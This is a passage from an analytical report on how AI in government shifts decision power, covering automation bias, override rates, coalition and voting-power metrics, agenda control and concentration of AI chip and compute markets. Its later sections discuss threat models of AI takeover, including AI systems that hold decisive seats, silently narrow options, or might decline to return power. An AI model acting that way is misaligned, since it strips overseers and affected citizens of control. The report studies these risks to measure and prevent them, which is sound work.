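In both departments the legal power remains with the agency head, who signs the final rule. The White House and its appointees chose the aim. The data are mostly statutes and existing regulations, which anyone can read. Agency lawyers see the draft but have little time to review it, since 1,083 sections in two weeks is roughly 77 a day. Appeals are stronger here than in the benefits agency. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, answer public comments and defend its reasons in court, and a judge can strike down a badly reasoned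 rule whether a person or a machine drafted it. In April 2025, however, Trump told agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful without inviting comments, wherever an exception in the law allowed it, which removes one chance for outsiders to catch the tool's mistakes.

Drafting by AI therefore doesn't mean that AI makes the rules. Officials are most likely to have handed over the selection of sections, since a lawyer with 77 to clear will look hardest at the ones the tool marked and may never open the others. That selection is a form of agenda control. Testing this would require knowing how often the lawyers rejected the tool's choices and how many bad rules it missed.

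The total number of AI projects does not show how far public decisions have been handed to machines. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses as of April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot, but an entry could be a transcription service or a system that flags people for investigation. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) worry a good deal about where the government's use of AI is heading, but they accepted in May that the most advanced AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

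### Do officials defer to algorithms?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments that tested for it in the Netherlands, two with 605 and 904 participants and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a personnel decision after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, but the civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that this was because of the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently brought down the Dutch government and in which the tax authority had used a discriminatory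 risk model to look for fraud.

These results show that officials defer to a machine about as much as to a person, which is sometimes misread as showing that they don't defer to machines. A caseworker who accepts nearly all of a senior colleague's advice may also accept nearly all of the software's recommendations, and the same software can advise every caseworker in the country at once.

Experiments with language models have found larger effects, although in other professions. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave management consultants a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong because the answer depended on a detail in some interview notes. About 84% of consultants working without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70% of those who had it. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted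 Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course in using AI. Every doctor could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

The second comparison is between bad advice and good advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It does show that, even with training and a medical degree, they didn't reliably catch the planted errors. Both studies used models well behind today's. Better models make fewer mistakes, but rare mistakes are harder for people to notice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures resembling baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures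 contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. If reviewing files is similar, caseworkers will catch a smaller share of the errors as the system improves.

### What a 2% override rate can hide

Agencies that want to show that people remain in charge often report an override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that the responsible humans reject. At the invented agency, caseworkers override 2% of the 20,000 refusals the system recommends each year, or 400. Such a low rate is consistent with an excellent system, but also with staff who have stopped thinking.

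To choose between them, the agency needs to know how many of the recommendations were wrong. It can ask experienced reviewers to decide a random sample of the same claims without seeing either the recommendation or what the caseworker did. Suppose the review finds that 12% of the recommended refusals, or 2,400 a year, are wrong. Even if every override was correct, the caseworkers caught only 400 of the 2,400 errors, or one in six, and 2,000 people wrongly lost a payment. The table shows how the conclusion changes with the result of the review. All the figures are invented.

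| Recommended refusals found wrong by blind review | Number wrong in a year | Most that 400 overrides could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | All of them |
| 4% | 800 | Half |
| 12% | 2,400 | One in six |

These are upper limits, because some overrides may be mistakes. If 100 of the 400 overrides granted claims that the system had rightly marked for refusal, the caseworkers caught only 300 of the system's errors, or one in eight. So the reviewers should look at overridden and accepted recommendations separately.

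A review of this kind is fairly cheap, since 1,000 randomly chosen files would let the agency estimate the 12% figure to within about two percentage points. Its main weakness is that reviewers make mistakes and disagree about borderline medical evidence. If two reviewers reach different answers on a tenth of the files, much of the 12% may be ordinary disagreement rather than machine error. The agency can at least measure how often reviewers disagree by having two people review each file.

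Caseworkers would also grant 12% of these claims if they never saw the advice, but those may not be the same claims that the reviewers think deserved to be granted. The matching percentages therefore don't show that the advice led caseworkers to reject claims they would otherwise have been right to grant. The agency can check whether the claims are the same by running the blind review on files from its trial.

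A high override rate is not reassuring either, because people may be rejecting the wrong advice. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations shown, but seeing them did not significantly improve the judge's predictions.

### Unauditable authority

If caseworkers miss most of the errors, claimants have to rely on appeals, auditors and courts. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI could make these ineffective too, and call the result "unauditable authority". They give three reasons and emphasize their combined effect most.

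One obstacle to tracing decisions is the difficulty, already described, of cross-examining a model about its reasons. Another is volume, because a caseworker handles hundreds of decisions while an AI system can handle millions, far more than any tribunal could read. AI could help check them, but then somebody has to understand and trust the system that checks. The last obstacle is legal secrecy, because trade secrets, privacy law and contract terms can keep a model's weights and training data from the people who would need to inspect them. For example, the Stimson Center notes that a constitutional challenge to COMPAS failed in the Wisconsin Supreme Court, even though the court acknowledged that the program was opaque.

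Human officials are opaque too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grant that a caseworker may act on intuition and write nothing down, but the objection is stronger than they allow, because people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. The shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Cross-examining them would not have revealed the real reason, because they did not know it.

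A machine is easier to examine than a caseworker in one respect. An auditor can give it the same claim again with one fact changed, such as the claimant's postcode, and see whether the answer changes, whereas a caseworker would remember the file. A large number of files also helps, because a bias too small to see in fifty may be plain in twenty thousand. Secrecy therefore probably does more damage than the other two causes, because it leaves an auditor with only the system's explanations, when access would let them learn a good deal about its behaviour without trusting those explanations.

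This works only if the agency has kept the right records. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want it to store, for every decision, the inputs, the model and prompt versions, the sources the system consulted and its uncertainty, in a form that allows comparison between cases. Without these records, an auditor could end up testing a different system from the one that refused the claim, because of a routine update by the supplier. They also propose requiring human sign-off for uses such as bail recommendations. This is less useful unless someone also measures which errors the signers catch.

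A claimant who is refused needs to know why, and whether that reason is true and lawful. Tests on thousands of files don't show this, though an auditor may use them to establish that the system is right 88% of the time. An agency could meet the claimant's need by making a caseworker write reasons for each refusal from the file, without copying the system's explanation, and by telling the tribunal to judge only those reasons. This would take many more caseworker hours, and the agency probably bought the software to reduce them.

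### Who gains when the machine decides

When a machine takes over decisions from caseworkers, the power they lose often goes to whoever controls the machine. Schneier and Sanders argue in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* that automation gives people at the top of an organisation more control over what happens below them. Newly elected leaders have always struggled to get a large civil service to do what they want, but they can easily change an AI model's instructions. They cite Ohio, where officials used AI to revise the state's whole administrative code and delete millions of words of outdated or redundant text. The same method could remove every provision that protects a particular group.

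*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) applies the idea to the US presidency. Some American lawyers hold that the constitution gives the president complete control over the executive branch. In practice, one person could never exercise such control over nearly three million employees, who can delay an order, misread it or never hear of it. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts that checks every memo and recommendation against what the president would probably want, including on questions the president has never thought about. In a small step in this direction, DOGE used one of Meta's language models in early 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. Since Rozenshtein's lecture, the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision has also extended the president's legal control over agencies that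 had been independent, with an exception for the Federal Reserve, according to The UnPopulist.

O'Keefe, Winter and Rozenshtein add that human subordinates sometimes refuse unlawful orders and sometimes report them to Congress or the press. AI systems that agencies have designed to be obedient and secretive would do neither by default.

It is debatable whether this is a loss for democracy. Voters chose the president and not the officials who slow things down, so tighter control might make government more responsive to voters. Rozenshtein considers this argument and rejects it, arguing that professional independence and expert dissent protect against tyranny. *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a critical review of Schneier and Sanders's work, argues that officials who deal with the public shape policy as often as they carry it out. For example, a caseworker who learns that a rule makes no sense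 for seasonal workers, and applies it leniently, is correcting for something the legislature did not foresee. Automating her job would stop her from making such corrections as well as from obstructing policy.

Some of the power may not reach the top. If a model of a president's opinions made decisions, the president could review only a few of them, so the staff who choose the model's training material and the samples for review would gain a great deal of influence. A minister also gains no power if the agency's staff no longer know how to adjust the software.

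An assessor can measure the upward shift by comparing what the same instruction achieves with and without the system. Suppose the invented agency's minister wants stricter treatment of claims for back pain. When caseworkers made the decisions, a similar instruction raised the refusal rate from 40% to 46%, because many of them thought it unfair and applied it loosely. With the system, an administrator changes a threshold and the rate rises from 40% to 58%. By Dahl's measure, the minister's power over these claims has tripled, from 0.06 to 0.18, although the law is the same. The assessor should also count the people who could have refused to carry out the instruction. If two administrators have replaced sixty caseworkers, someone is much less likely to object to an unlawful order before it takes effect.

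## Counting who can decide, and who sets the options

Many public decisions belong to a group, such as a court, a cabinet or a licensing committee. Suppose that claimants refused by the invented benefits agency can appeal to a five-member board, which needs three votes to decide. If AI takes over some of the board's work, an assessor needs to know which members can still settle an appeal together, and how many of them are people. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, propose a way to count this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision.

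### Decisive and minimal coalitions

A decisive coalition is a set of decision-makers who can settle an outcome if they agree, whatever the others want. On the five-member appeals board, any three or more members form one. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that stops being decisive if any member leaves, so on this board the minimal coalitions are the groups of exactly three. There are 10 such groups, and each member belongs to six of them.

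Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups can settle which decisions. The size of minimal coalitions is the number of members who have to agree, which is three on this board. Their composition is the mix of humans and AI systems in them, and on this board they are all human. An assessor can work out all three metrics from the board's rules and its list of members, which is much cheaper than running a randomised trial.

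The number of coalitions that can force an outcome may depend on the outcome. Suppose the law required all five board members to agree to grant an appeal. Any single member could then make a refusal stand. An AI system with one seat could block every appeal without being able to grant any on its own. An assessor who counted only the coalitions that can grant appeals would miss this power to block.

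### The end state and Arrow's theorem

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, so nobody can settle anything unless all its members agree. Because the definition does not mention machines, three generals who run a country and decide everything unanimously would fit it too. An assessor therefore also has to look at who the members are.

If the coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator, and the best-known result in social choice theory is about dictators. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked which methods can turn individual rankings of some options into one group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions. The method must work for any rankings people might have and always produce a proper ranking, with no cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's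 choice between two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No one person's preferences may always prevail. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method meets all of these conditions.

The usual proof works by shrinking decisive coalitions. Everyone together is decisive, because the group has to respect unanimous preferences. Suppose a decisive coalition of two or more people is split into two camps. The first camp ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the coalition ranks them C, A, B. Both camps prefer B to C, so the group must put B above C. If the group also puts B above A, the second camp has got its way against everybody else. If it does not, then A is at least level with B and therefore above C, so the first camp has got its way against everybody else. Either way, one camp has won alone on one pair of options. A further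 step shows that it can win alone on every pair, so it is itself decisive. Repeating the argument shrinks the coalition until one person is left.

Arrow's theorem helps to explain why decisive coalitions are natural to count, but it does not predict that AI will push a society towards the end state. It applies equally to groups with no machines in them, and real groups avoid a dictator by breaking one of the other conditions. Majority voting breaks the condition that rules out circles. If three people have the three rankings in the proof, majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then determine the winner. A chair who wants A puts B against C first, and then puts the winner, B, against A. Starting with A against C would produce B, and starting with A against B would produce C.

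### Fewer humans decide

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people could lose their part in decisions. In the first, human disenfranchisement, fewer humans have a role in deciding. If the agency cuts its board from five members to three and requires two votes, the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and each needs two people instead of three. A board reduced to a single adjudicator has reached the end state of this pathway, even though the adjudicator is human.

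An agency can usually get this effect without abolishing seats. Suppose the board receives 5,000 appeals a year, and the agency lets software close 2,000 of them as late or hopeless before any member sees them. The board can still truthfully report 10 minimal coalitions, all human, but that count applies to only 60% of appeals. No group of board members decides the other 40%. An assessor should therefore report the count together with the share of cases it covers.

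### AI systems take seats

The second pathway is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems become members of the group that decides. Suppose two of the five seats go to copies of one model that always vote the same way. The copies act as one member with two votes, alongside three humans with one vote each. Any one human can win with the AI, and the three humans can win together without it. That makes four minimal coalitions, three of which include the AI.

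The Banzhaf index uses this to measure voting power. The lawyer John Banzhaf devised it in the 1960s to criticise a New York county board on which some members' votes could never change a result. A member is critical to a decisive coalition if it would stop being decisive without them. Each member's score is the number of coalitions to which they are critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

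On the mixed board, the AI is critical in the six coalitions where one or two humans join it. It is not critical when all three do, since they could win without it. Each human is critical in two coalitions, one with the AI alone and one with the other two humans. The total is 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12, so the AI has 6/12, or 50%, of the voting power and each human has 2/12, or 16.7%. The AI's share of the power exceeds its 40% share of the seats because its two votes decide the outcome whenever the humans split two to one.

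The table shows what happens as the agency hands over one seat after another.

| Seats held by copies of one model | Minimal coalitions | Of these, all human | Voting power of the AI | Voting power of each human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | none | 20% |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Each step replaces one person, but the AI's share of power rises by 20 points, then 30, then 50. Moon and Boudreaux want governments to track these numbers over time partly to detect this kind of acceleration, because each change might not look alarming on its own.

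These percentages understate how much power the humans lose. Suppose every member votes by tossing a coin. Each member's vote would then decide 37.5% of appeals on the all-human board. On the board with two AI seats, each human's vote would decide 25% and the AI's would decide 75%. Under the coin-toss assumption, these figures are also Dahl's measure of each member's power over the result. A human's chance of deciding an appeal therefore falls by a third, while their share of the total falls by only a sixth, from 20% to 16.7%.

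The Banzhaf index of 75% assumes that members vote as if tossing coins, which people do not do. If the board's records show that its three human members agree in 80% of appeals, the AI can settle only the remaining 20%. Those are probably the difficult appeals, though, where a claimant most needs the board. An assessor should report both the index, which measures how much power the rules give the AI, and the share of past appeals in which the AI could have settled the outcome.

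The result also depends on the two copies always agreeing. If they voted independently, each would have 20% of the power, or 40% together, the same as their share of seats. Whether they agree is easy to check by giving both copies the same few hundred old appeals and counting disagreements. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when several agents amount to one, but leaves to future work a theory that would predict when this happens. The copies can act as a bloc without coordinating, for example when both make the same mistake in reading a certain kind of medical report.

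Moon and Boudreaux suggest, as one remedy, requiring a minimum number of humans in each decisive coalition for high-stakes decisions. If the mixed board needed three votes, including those of at least two humans, the AI and a single human could no longer win. There would still be four minimal coalitions, but the AI's share of voting power would fall from 50% to 25%, the same as each human's.

The rule also creates deadlocks. If two humans want to grant an appeal and the AI sides with the third, neither side has a decisive coalition. On the coin-toss assumption, the AI and one human would oppose the other two humans in 37.5% of appeals, counting both those where the pair favors granting and those where it favors refusing. If the original refusal stands whenever the board is deadlocked, the AI and one human can still defeat an appeal, so the minimum protects claimants much less than it seems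 to. Sending deadlocked appeals to a fresh panel of humans would fix this, but it would use up some of the staff time the agency hoped to save.

### Whose vote an AI casts

So far we have counted the AI as a separate member. But somebody chose the model, wrote its instructions and can replace it. If the agency's managers do these things, they have gained two votes on a board that is supposed to check their decisions. If the supplier can change the model without asking anyone, those votes may belong more to the supplier.

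It also makes sense to count by who controls each vote. Suppose the managers control the two AI seats, and one of the three humans is a former colleague who always votes as they would like. Counting by seat gives four minimal coalitions and assigns the AI half the power, but counting by controller gives the managers three of the five votes, enough to decide everything. If instead the agency ran one AI seat and an opposing claimants' charity ran the other, with different instructions, the two votes might cancel out.

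Proposals to give every citizen an AI representative raise the same question on a much larger scale. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes an enormous legislature in which millions of personal AIs, each trained on one person's beliefs and preferences, would debate and vote. The idea is older than current AI. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) includes a short story about Sylvia, whose "voting avatar" prepares her votes each day. She can instruct it, but on most days she ignores its message.

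If Sylvia's avatar votes as she would have voted, the votes remain hers, and she may gain influence by taking part in decisions she would otherwise have skipped. But the avatar prepares her votes partly by searching the internet for opinions and consulting influential avatars. If most avatars follow the same few others, a legislature with millions of votes may have only a handful of independent ones. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) raises a similar worry about suppliers. If a few companies make most of the models, decisions that millions of people used to make separately may in effect come from a few sources.

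*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes separate questions on how far people trust AI agents to represent individuals, communities and organisations. But people may trust an agent that represents them inaccurately. To test accuracy, an assessor could ask a random sample of citizens how they would vote on a bill before they learn how their avatars voted. The assessor could also run the avatars again after a software update. If thousands of avatars' votes shift in the same direction while the citizens' opinions stay the same, the supplier has more power than any voter.

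### A seat is not the same as influence

The opposite mistake is to count a vote as human when the person casting it follows a machine. Suppose all five board members are people, but each reads an AI-written draft decision before voting, and three of them always accept it. The official count is still 10 minimal coalitions and no AI members, but in practice the draft decides every appeal. The last row of the table shows this case.

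An assessor can find out by hiding the draft in a random selection of appeals, as in the caseworkers' trial, and checking which members vote differently. Members who vote the same way without the draft should still count as independent. The assessor can then repeat the coalition count, treating the others as a bloc. This gives up the model's main practical advantage, that its numbers come straight from the rules, but it is hard to see how else to apply it to offices where people sign what a machine has written.

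We also learn little from counting seats about the people a decision affects. A board of five humans that takes three years to hear an appeal may leave a claimant worse off than a mixed board that takes three weeks. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power differently, as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and accounts for people's beliefs, social norms and limited rationality. By that standard, the faster board might give claimants more power even though fewer humans sit on it. But calculating such a measure requires a good model of how the world responds to what people do, and the paper doesn't address how to train one. A coalition count requires only the rules and the membership list, so it is the more practical measure of who decides, though it doesn't measure how much power claimants have.

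### AI sets the options

The third pathway is agenda control, the power to decide which options reach the people who choose. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the subtlest of the three, because an AI system that casts no vote can still remove options without people ever learning they existed.

The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed in the 1970s how much power setting the options can give. They considered officials who propose a level of spending to voters, who can only accept it or keep what they have. Suppose the invented board also sets the standard monthly payment for certain conditions. Its middle member thinks 1,000 a month would be right, which we can call position 0. The current payment is 1,100, which is 10% higher, so its position is 10. Software prepares a single proposal, and the board can only accept it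 or keep the current payment.

If the software proposes −8, a payment of 920, the middle member will vote for it, because 8% too little is closer to what they want than 10% too much. Everyone who wanted a lower payment than the middle member will also vote for it, which makes a majority. The payment moves by 18 points but ends up almost as far from the board's preference as it started. The board would have chosen 0 if the software had proposed it.

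Any proposal between −10 and 10 would pass, but if the payment were already at 2, nothing below −2 could pass. Whoever sets the options therefore has more power when the board dislikes the present arrangement more. The power to reject a proposal does not protect people much when they badly want a change, because rejecting it leaves them with something they like even less.

The example assumes that members only compare distances. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) uses the same rule for its simplest simulated voters, in a system where a mediator proposes compromises to groups. It also simulates more altruistic voters, who sometimes accept a proposal further from their own ideal. Such voters make it easier to reach an agreement, but presumably also make it easier for a biased mediator to get its proposals accepted.

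Coalition counts don't measure any of this. The board that voted for −8 had five human members and 10 minimal coalitions, and each seat held 20% of the voting power. These figures would have been the same if someone had proposed 0.

Civil servants have always drafted the options that ministers choose from, and a minister who can send the list back or add to it is still in charge to a considerable extent. Boudreaux's claim that humans will no longer be in charge once AI has shaped all the options they see therefore seems too strong. In the setter model, a single member with the right to propose an amendment can bring the payment back to 0, provided they think of the amendment. Removing that right, or leaving members too little time to use it, does more damage than having software write the list.

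US agencies already use AI at this stage to sort public comments on proposed rules into categories, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group strongly critical of the Trump administration. If software files a detailed legal objection under "general opposition", the official who reads the summary will see only that one more person opposes the rule, and may never see the argument. The agencies' use of these tools does not show that any comment went unheard.

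### How to measure agenda control

One method is to audit the options the software rejected. Suppose the software selects from 12 possible remedies for each appeal, such as a partial payment or a new medical examination, and shows the board three. The agency would have to record the other nine. For 200 appeals, the assessor picks one rejected remedy at random and shows it to the members alongside the original three, without saying which is which. If they prefer the rejected remedy in 30 of the 200, the software is leaving out a better remedy in at least 15% of appeals. The real figure is probably higher, since the members saw only one of the nine rejected remedies each time.

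If members almost never prefer a rejected remedy, the software is saving them time without taking away much of their choice. But the audit will miss options that the software never considered. To catch these, members can write down their own remedies before they see the shortlist. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

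The other method is to randomise the shortlists. In half of the appeals, chosen at random, the board sees the software's three remedies, and in the other half it sees all 12. Suppose the board restores the full payment in 30% of the first group and 42% of the second. The shortlist has then reduced the chance of a full payment by 12 percentage points, even though humans cast every vote freely. With 500 appeals in each group, the margin of error would be about six points. Randomising the order of the remedies would also show whether members favour whichever comes first.

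Randomising is fairer if it only adds options, because a claimant could reasonably object to an experiment that hid a remedy the law entitled them to. The trial also works poorly if members shown 12 remedies get tired and pick one of the first few. Showing the software's three plus three of the others, chosen at random, would reduce that problem.

### Is the end state permanent?

Moon and Boudreaux present the end state, in which one coalition decides everything, as a way to monitor how close a society is to losing control irreversibly. The mathematics identifies that state but doesn't show whether people could leave it. For that, they rely on what "several theories suggest" about skills, institutions and political standing disappearing past some threshold.

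In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives the reasons informally: AI systems in control might choose not to give power back, people might no longer have the expertise to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated. These reasons are plausible, but they don't follow from counting coalitions. If copies of one model held three of the appeals board's five seats, the board would have reached the end state for appeals, but Parliament could still replace all three copies with people next month. Conversely, a board with five human members might be unable to work without its software because nobody remembers how to judge a medical report.

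The words "all choices" matter because a coalition that decides every appeal is much less secure than one that also decides who sits on the board, who can change the law and who commands the police. An assessor should therefore repeat the count for the body that could reform the board, in this case Parliament. If humans can still form a majority there without any AI's support, the board's end state is a serious local problem but not a permanent loss of authority.

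*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates these matters with two quantities. The first is how much influence humans have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the probability that humans keep meaningful influence or regain it, given that a particular hazardous process has begun. The first can be low while the second is high, as when a government hands a task to machines during an emergency and has a tested plan for taking it back. Coalition counts can help measure the first. Estimating the second requires evidence about skills, costs and legal powers, so Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making.

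### Agency audits

Moon and Boudreaux point out that developers and governments test AI models for capabilities, safety and alignment, but not for their effects on human decision-making. They want researchers to design benchmarks that detect when an AI system reduces the number of humans in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes, or shapes which alternatives reach people. They also suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treat the make-up of coalitions as a measurable part of AI risk.

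Boudreaux calls such tests agency audits. In June 2026 he told RAND that he and his colleagues were still developing them, and that governments, companies and researchers could eventually use them to assess each new model. In the meantime, he suggested tracking trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of tasks one system handles.

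Testing each new model in this way will be difficult, because the number of humans in a decisive coalition depends mostly on the institution. The same model might correct spelling for one appeals board and hold two seats on another. A test before release could still examine how the model behaves when given a role. For instance, testers could give it 12 remedies, ask for the best three, and check whether it drops the ones that experienced board members would have chosen. They could also check whether two copies with different instructions still vote together. The rest of the audit would have to be done at the agency, and repeated whenever the agency changes its rules, supplier or model.

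## Measuring how concentrated control over AI is

An audit of one agency can't show whether the agency could have bought its AI from somebody else. If every possible supplier rents computers from the same company, or depends on chips from the same factory, switching suppliers may leave the same people in control. So an assessor also has to measure how concentrated control over AI is.

Control over AI has to be measured in several ways, because different firms dominate different parts of the supply chain. Some companies design chips and others manufacture them. Large technology firms buy millions of these chips and rent out much of the computing power. Laboratories use it to train models, and software companies build the models into applications such as the benefits agency's claims system. OpenAI probably uses more computing power than any other AI developer but owns very little of it, so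 a measure based only on ownership would largely miss it.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. The US Department of Justice gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%:

30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 2,600

A monopolist would score 10,000 and a hundred equal firms would score 100. Because the shares are squared, one large firm counts for more than several small ones with the same combined share, and an assessor who can't identify every small firm loses little accuracy.

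Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with a score between 1,000 and 1,800 is moderately concentrated, and one above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The FTC, one of the two federal agencies that review mergers, confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still cites them. Regulators use these thresholds to decide which mergers to examine more closely. A high score doesn't mean that a company has done anything wrong, and the thresholds don't measure political power.

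### Chipmaking and chip design

Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Squaring 90 gives 8,100, so the index for this layer is at least about 8,100, whoever makes the rest. A broader definition of "most advanced" would lower this figure.

For chip design, the research group Epoch AI estimates how many chips five leading designers sell each quarter. It converts them into a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia's chips provided 61.0% of the computing power sold, Google's 20.5%, Amazon's 10.0%, AMD's 5.2% and Huawei's 3.4%. The index is

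61.0² + 20.5² + 10.0² + 5.2² + 3.4² ≈ 4,280

which is more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, part of a series sponsored by the company Terzo, gives Nvidia 65.5% in the following quarter, which raises the index to about 4,820.

The result depends on whether chips are counted by computing power or by spending. By spending, Nvidia's share in the third quarter was 77% and the index was about 6,100. Part of the difference is because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. Stead and Hobbs's figure of 83% for Nvidia in early 2026 is also a share by value, so it doesn't mean that Nvidia's share of computing power has jumped from 61%. Computing power is the better measure of who could train or run AI, while spending better shows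 who collects the money, which a company can use to lobby or to buy rivals.

Epoch is least sure of its numbers for Amazon, but doubling them would lower the index only to about 3,780. Chip design also seems to have been concentrated already in the first quarter of 2024, for which the same calculation gives about 4,250.

### Who owns the computing power, and who uses it

By the end of 2025 the world had AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists Epoch's estimates for the largest owners, given here with their approximate shares of the total: 5 million for Google (25%), just under 3.5 million for Microsoft (17.5%), 2.5 million for Amazon (12.5%), 2.25 million for Meta (11%) and just over 1 million for Oracle (5%). Together these shares contribute about 1,240 points to the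 index. Every other owner is smaller than Oracle, so the rest can add at most about 140 points. The market is therefore moderately concentrated by the US standard.

Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing power. Epoch AI calculates that those three own about 55%, and that all five companies together own 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

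All five companies have their headquarters in the United States, so a score below 1,400 may falsely reassure other governments. Counting by country instead of by company gives the United States at least 71% and an index above 5,000. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and computing power that they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Headquarters don't fully determine which government has control, because American firms often build data centres in other countries, where the local government could inspect, tax or close them.

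Measuring concentration by who uses AI chips gives a different result again. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are highly uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. If these five laboratories are treated as the whole market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 2,200. But they used only about 31% of the world's AI computing power, and if their shares are calculated from the world total, they contribute about 210 points to the index.

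The same laboratories can therefore fall above the threshold or far below it, depending on how an assessor defines the market. A narrow definition is suited to studying who can train the most capable models, and a wide one to studying who can run AI at all.

The index also overstates how separate the companies are. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use "rentership" for arrangements like this, in which a few owners keep control of the infrastructure. Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy* reports that Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of Google's chips, and that Google and Amazon are its two largest investors. So Google competes with Anthropic while also supplying its chips, renting it computers and owning part of it.

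Applications are the hardest layer to measure, because a global share would combine products that can't replace each other, such as chatbots and claims software. It makes more sense to measure one task at a time. Suppose three firms sell software for assessing disability claims, and they supply six, three and one of a country's ten benefits agencies. The index would be 60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600.

| Layer | What the shares measure | Largest shares | Index |
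|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking | Most advanced chips made | TSMC 90% | At least 8,100 |
| Chip design | Computing power sold, third quarter of 2025 | Nvidia 61%, Google 20%, Amazon 10% | 4,280 |
| Computing power | Computing power owned, end of 2025 | Google 25%, Microsoft 17%, Amazon 12% | 1,240 to 1,380 |
| Models | Computing power used by five leading laboratories, December 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19% | 2,200 |
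| Applications | Depends on the task | No reliable global figure | None |

### Who controls the companies

The index treats each company as a single actor, so Meta would get the same score whether one person or a million shareholders controlled it. To find out who controls a company, an assessor can ask who appoints the directors and who can dismiss or overrule the people in charge.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 but gave the buyers almost no control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's shares, elects a majority of the directors. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and the seven co-founders hold that share through a company they own.

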